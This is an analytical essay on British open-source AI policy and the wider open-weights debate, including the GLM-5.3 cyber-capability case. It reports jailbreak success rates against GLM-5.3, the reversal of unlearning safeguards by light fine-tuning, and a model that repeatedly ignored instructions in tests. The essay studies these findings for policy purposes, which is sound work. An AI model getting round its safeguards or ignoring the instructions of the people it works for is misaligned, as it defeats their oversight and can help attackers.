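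The open-source fund is very small beside the rest of the government's spending on AI. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British start-ups, has £500 million, and a single company it backs can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, six times what the entire open-source fund offers, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in the unit's first three months. A separate *AI open access call* offers applicants up to 8 million hours. The government has thus gone a long way towards providing public computing power, one of the options Demos set out, though it can be used to train closed models as easily as open ones.

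OpenUK reports that the government has announced investment in a British frontier model from a consortium called Lumen, and that a founder of Cosine, the company backing it, has indicated that the model will not be open source. Locai Labs, a small British company, takes the cheaper route of adapting foreign open-weight models to British languages and law. When it first trained one on Welsh, the model's scores in mathematics, science and safety fell by about half. To fix this, the company mixed the Welsh material with text generated by the model, so that the model kept its earlier abilities. Locai Labs openly releases its adapted models and the training data it constructs, and has received public computing power for research.

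A longer-term investment is closer to what Demos had in mind. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, has announced the launch of two laboratories to develop open-source technology and reduce reliance on large companies. Neowin's *UK funds £60M AI labs to challenge US tech dominance* reports that Oxford and University College London will share £60 million over six years. That is about £5 million a year each, enough for serious research but far below the cost of training a leading model.

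Data policy has moved less. OpenUK reports that, after several consultations, successive governments have still not decided whether developers may train AI on publicly available copyrighted material. It adds that politicians treat this as a fight between the creative industries and AI companies and forget researchers and open-source developers. The uncertainty may be worst for the most open developers, because copyright holders can see exactly what is in a published training dataset.

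The AI Security Institute already offers some of the help with safety evaluation that the menu proposed, through Inspect, its open-source software for testing models. It published Inspect in May 2024, before the Demos workshop, so the report cannot have prompted it. Institute staff also worked on the enclave trial and the study of filtered training data, both of which fit the proposal for threat modelling and risk mitigation. However, the institute has narrowed its scope, and OpenUK says it dropped research on AI-enabled fraud, radicalisation and intimate imagery. Neither the June announcement nor OpenUK's account of British policy credits Demos with any of these measures.

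Narayan said in June that the young developers would be at the heart of the "government's open source AI strategy", according to Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*. A month later, OpenUK found little open-source policy beyond the minister's own initiatives. These included a fellowship programme in which ten fellows, paid for by Meta, worked in the public sector on Meta's Llama models. The government calls the programme "open-source", although OpenUK, which supported the launch of Llama 2, says that model was never open source. The EU has a formal Open Source Strategy, and ENS's *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) treats European support for open-source AI as settled and discusses how to organise it.

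Of the measures proposed, the government has done least on regulation. The promised AI bill never appeared, and regulators in each sector apply existing law instead. Without a bill, developers of closed models have no general duty in Britain to disclose how those models work, and there are no new obligations from which open models could be exempted. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department and gave the AI minister a seat in Cabinet.

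## Reception and the open-weights debate, late 2024 to 2026

*Open Horizons* drew few responses, mostly from organisations that already favoured open technology. OpenUK gave the fullest, a summary of about a page in its December 2024 survey, alongside summaries of reports by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and others. It described the policy options without judging whether they would work. OpenMined, many of whose projects appear in the report, welcomed it. The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an Australian online library, catalogued it.

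The most prominent citation is in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a safeguards update with an advisory panel from 30 countries. The update endorses no particular policy, so the citation shows that specialists knew of *Open Horizons* but not that they agreed with it.

OpenUK also recorded that Demos took its definition of openness from the Columbia Convening. The definition covers how a developer distributes and licenses a model, who can access its components, and how much outsiders can see of its safety guardrails, with open-source AI as one narrow case. Under this definition, a company that publishes full details of its safeguards becomes somewhat more open even if it never releases weights, which helps explain why Open Horizons recommends transparency standards for closed models. The drawback is that people can't tell from the description "more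 open" whether they can download a model.

### Later versions of the gradient

Later work on degrees of openness draws on ideas that predate the Demos report. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) credited the spectrum of openness to Solaiman's 2023 paper. Lambert's main example of a model partway along the spectrum was Nvidia's Nemotron, which comes with a good amount, but not all, of its training data.

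Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), argue that a single spectrum cannot describe how open an AI system is. They give each component its own spectrum, including inputs such as computing power and labour that are never part of a release. They see no reason to want every component as open as possible, because more openness in one can help one policy goal and harm another. For example, a government that wanted scrutiny but feared misuse could press a company to document its training data while leaving the weights private. This complicates the exemptions on the Demos menu, because a rule that rewards "openness" has to specify which component must be open and what the public gains from it.

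*Beyond Release* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2025) made a different correction by separating release from access. Release determines whether a component is available, while access depends on whether people have the computing power, skill and practical reason to use it. A closed chatbot that runs on any phone may therefore be more accessible than an open-weight model that needs a rack of expensive chips. So the number of people who could misuse a model depends on more than its position on the gradient, and it can grow later without any decision by the developer, as hardware gets cheaper and volunteers write software that is easier to use.

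The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts safety first. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, its researchers Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel observed that governments from Brussels to Beijing were promoting open models while leaving the risks largely unaddressed. Under the tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary*, a developer earns a more open release by rigorously assessing the risks and demonstrating that the model is safe. *Open Horizons* also asked what evidence should come before a release, but *Beyond the Binary* makes such evidence a condition of a more open release.

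But someone has to decide what counts as a demonstration. *Beyond the Binary* found that safety practices differed greatly between developers and countries, and that developers had no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Until they have one, each developer sets its own tiers, and a cautious company can lose customers to one with less strict tiers.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

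All of these schemes face the objection that publishing weights, unlike the other steps on the gradient, is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) made this point, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a section on open-weight models in its chapter on managing risk.

Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also reviewed attempts to make published weights safer. "Unlearning" methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but researchers had reversed them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the training data was more robust. Overall, Bengio and colleagues called the techniques for making open-weight models safer immature. They had not matured much a year later. According to *Media Monitor* (2026),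 MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that a recent preprint had found no method that withstands every kind of tampering.

Supporters of open weights can reply that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers with ten attempts got past those safeguards about half the time. However, the provider of a closed model can notice the attempts and respond, while an attacker who has downloaded a model can make unlimited attempts in private.

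A better reply is that developers can give defenders a capable model some months before publishing it, so that defenders can fix many of the weaknesses it would expose. This is the reasoning behind staged release, which a Chinese company tried a version of in August 2026.

### The test case of GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools entirely by itself. It gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on a later model.

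That model came from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. On 14 August the company warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

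Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. In its view, a few closed companies should not control these tools. Z.ai had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. Critics answered that these protections are harder to enforce once the model has been downloaded.

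GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered the model. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic sells a closed rival to GLM-5.3, and it chose the attacks and ran the comparison with its own products. But outside testers broadly agreed with Anthropic about the model's abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Irregular, a security research firm, tested it on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available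 model but behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model also repeatedly ignored instructions.

These tests measure ability and obedience in simulations. Evidence of real damage is harder to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a long-standing supporter of open models, reconsidered their cyber risks in late October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". Lambert saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but thought the strain on emergency security teams also seemed to show that the system was working. A surge in disclosures alone cannot settle the marginal-risk question, because it does not show whether open or closed models found the flaws,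 and disclosed flaws can be repaired.

The case gives a rough idea of how much time restricting a model gives defenders. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap for two earlier open models, which performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anthropic's restrictions therefore gave defenders about four months to repair as much as they could. Z.ai's own delay added two weeks, and since the company fixed its length at the start, it worked more as a short head start than as a test the model had to pass.

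Closed access can also hinder defenders. MIT Technology Review reported that when the AI company Hugging Face wanted to analyse a hack carried out by OpenAI's agents in July, its questions set off the security filters of closed models, so it used an open one. Filters that cannot distinguish investigators from intruders will sometimes block legitimate investigations. The vetting used in Project Glasswing addresses this problem for large, well-known organisations, but it does less for a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and has no credentials.

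### The political argument over open weights

By the time Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the dispute had become openly political. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted a letter from 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warning the US government against restricting open models too heavily. Tech Policy Press described a contest between a US strategy of keeping its lead through control and a Chinese strategy of spreading its technology as widely as possible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available.

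Companies on both sides of the debate have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. A company can still be right about a policy that benefits it, but Nvidia's claims about safety deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argued that open models are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would favour companies with closed models at home and give other countries the lead in open ones. Other countries had largely taken that lead already. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) noted that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and urged the government to make safer American ones a national priority.

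Hedlin's proposal would help businesses that want a well-made open model and currently have to choose a Chinese one. It would do little about deliberate misuse, because a criminal can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. An American ban on publishing weights would also do little about misuse, since it would not remove existing copies of GLM-5.3. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

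### Whether openness spreads power

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, disputes the claim behind much of the case for open weights, that they keep a few companies from controlling AI. It examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build AI. Openness can make a system more transparent and let others reuse and extend it, and the most open systems allow some oversight and some experiments on top of existing models. But the paper concludes that openness alone does not change the concentration of power. Large companies had already turned many open-source software projects to their own advantage, and talk of "open" AI often helps them do so again.

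The objection does not depend on the safety argument, and it applies with some force to open weights as companies now publish them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) judged such releases by the freedoms expected of open-source software. Without the data, outsiders can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it, so they still depend on the original developer for its successor.

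RedMonk (2026), a firm of software industry analysts, found that developers often changed their release terms from one version to the next. OpenAI went from an open GPT-2 to a closed GPT-3, then back to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with the closed Muse Spark, which it promised to open but had not by early September 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot put a more restrictive licence on K3 than on K2, while Alibaba made its terms less restrictive.

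In October, Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models was preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. In 2023, she and her GovAI co-authors had been most sceptical about this benefit. Her emphasis has changed, but the two positions are compatible, since the clearest argument for openness need not justify every release.

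A report by the Tony Blair Institute advises middle powers that cannot afford to compete at the frontier to build their own capability on open technology instead of chasing the leading models. A foreword written on Ukraine's behalf says the country chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". Mozilla's smaller examples are a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava without a signal.

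The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in December 2026, makes the strongest claim, calling open weights the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. When dissidents run a model on their own computers, no company has records of their use to hand over, and no government can order a company to switch the model off. That is an advantage, though it is awkward that so many of the best open models come from companies under Chinese jurisdiction.

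These examples answer only part of the *Nature* paper's argument. They show that open weights let people use AI on their own terms, which matters greatly to a dissident or a ministry in wartime. Ukraine can run its copy of Gemma for as long as it likes, but Google still decides what goes into the next version and whether to release it. Spreading that control would take public computing power, data and skilled staff, which the investment half of the Demos menu and *The Open Dividend* both address.

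### The middle options in use

In September 2026, 51% of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking were open in some way. Developers have also adopted several of the options between open and fully closed that people proposed in 2023 and 2024.

Vetted access is the most established approach. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.ai's temporary one. Vetted access closely resembles the structured access that Seger and colleagues recommended, and their worry about structured access remains because the company decides who qualifies.

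Developers have also begun to test how dangerous a model could become if others modified it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites an OpenAI study from August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and in biology it was at most slightly more capable than existing open models. Both camps had asked for this kind of marginal-risk assessment, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. But OpenAI both ran the test and judged the result, and the baseline of existing open models rises with each release.

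Many experts favour staged release, according to MIT Technology Review, and Z.ai's two-week version is very short. One person quoted by Baptista and Chen nevertheless saw the precautions as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way.

A company can easily draw up a list of approved users, run an extra round of tests or postpone a release without new technology, and it can drop any of these practices just as easily. The more ambitious proposals in *Open Horizons*, such as secure enclaves and separate stores of sensitive knowledge, would need new engineering. Shared control would also need a company willing to give other organisations a veto over its model.
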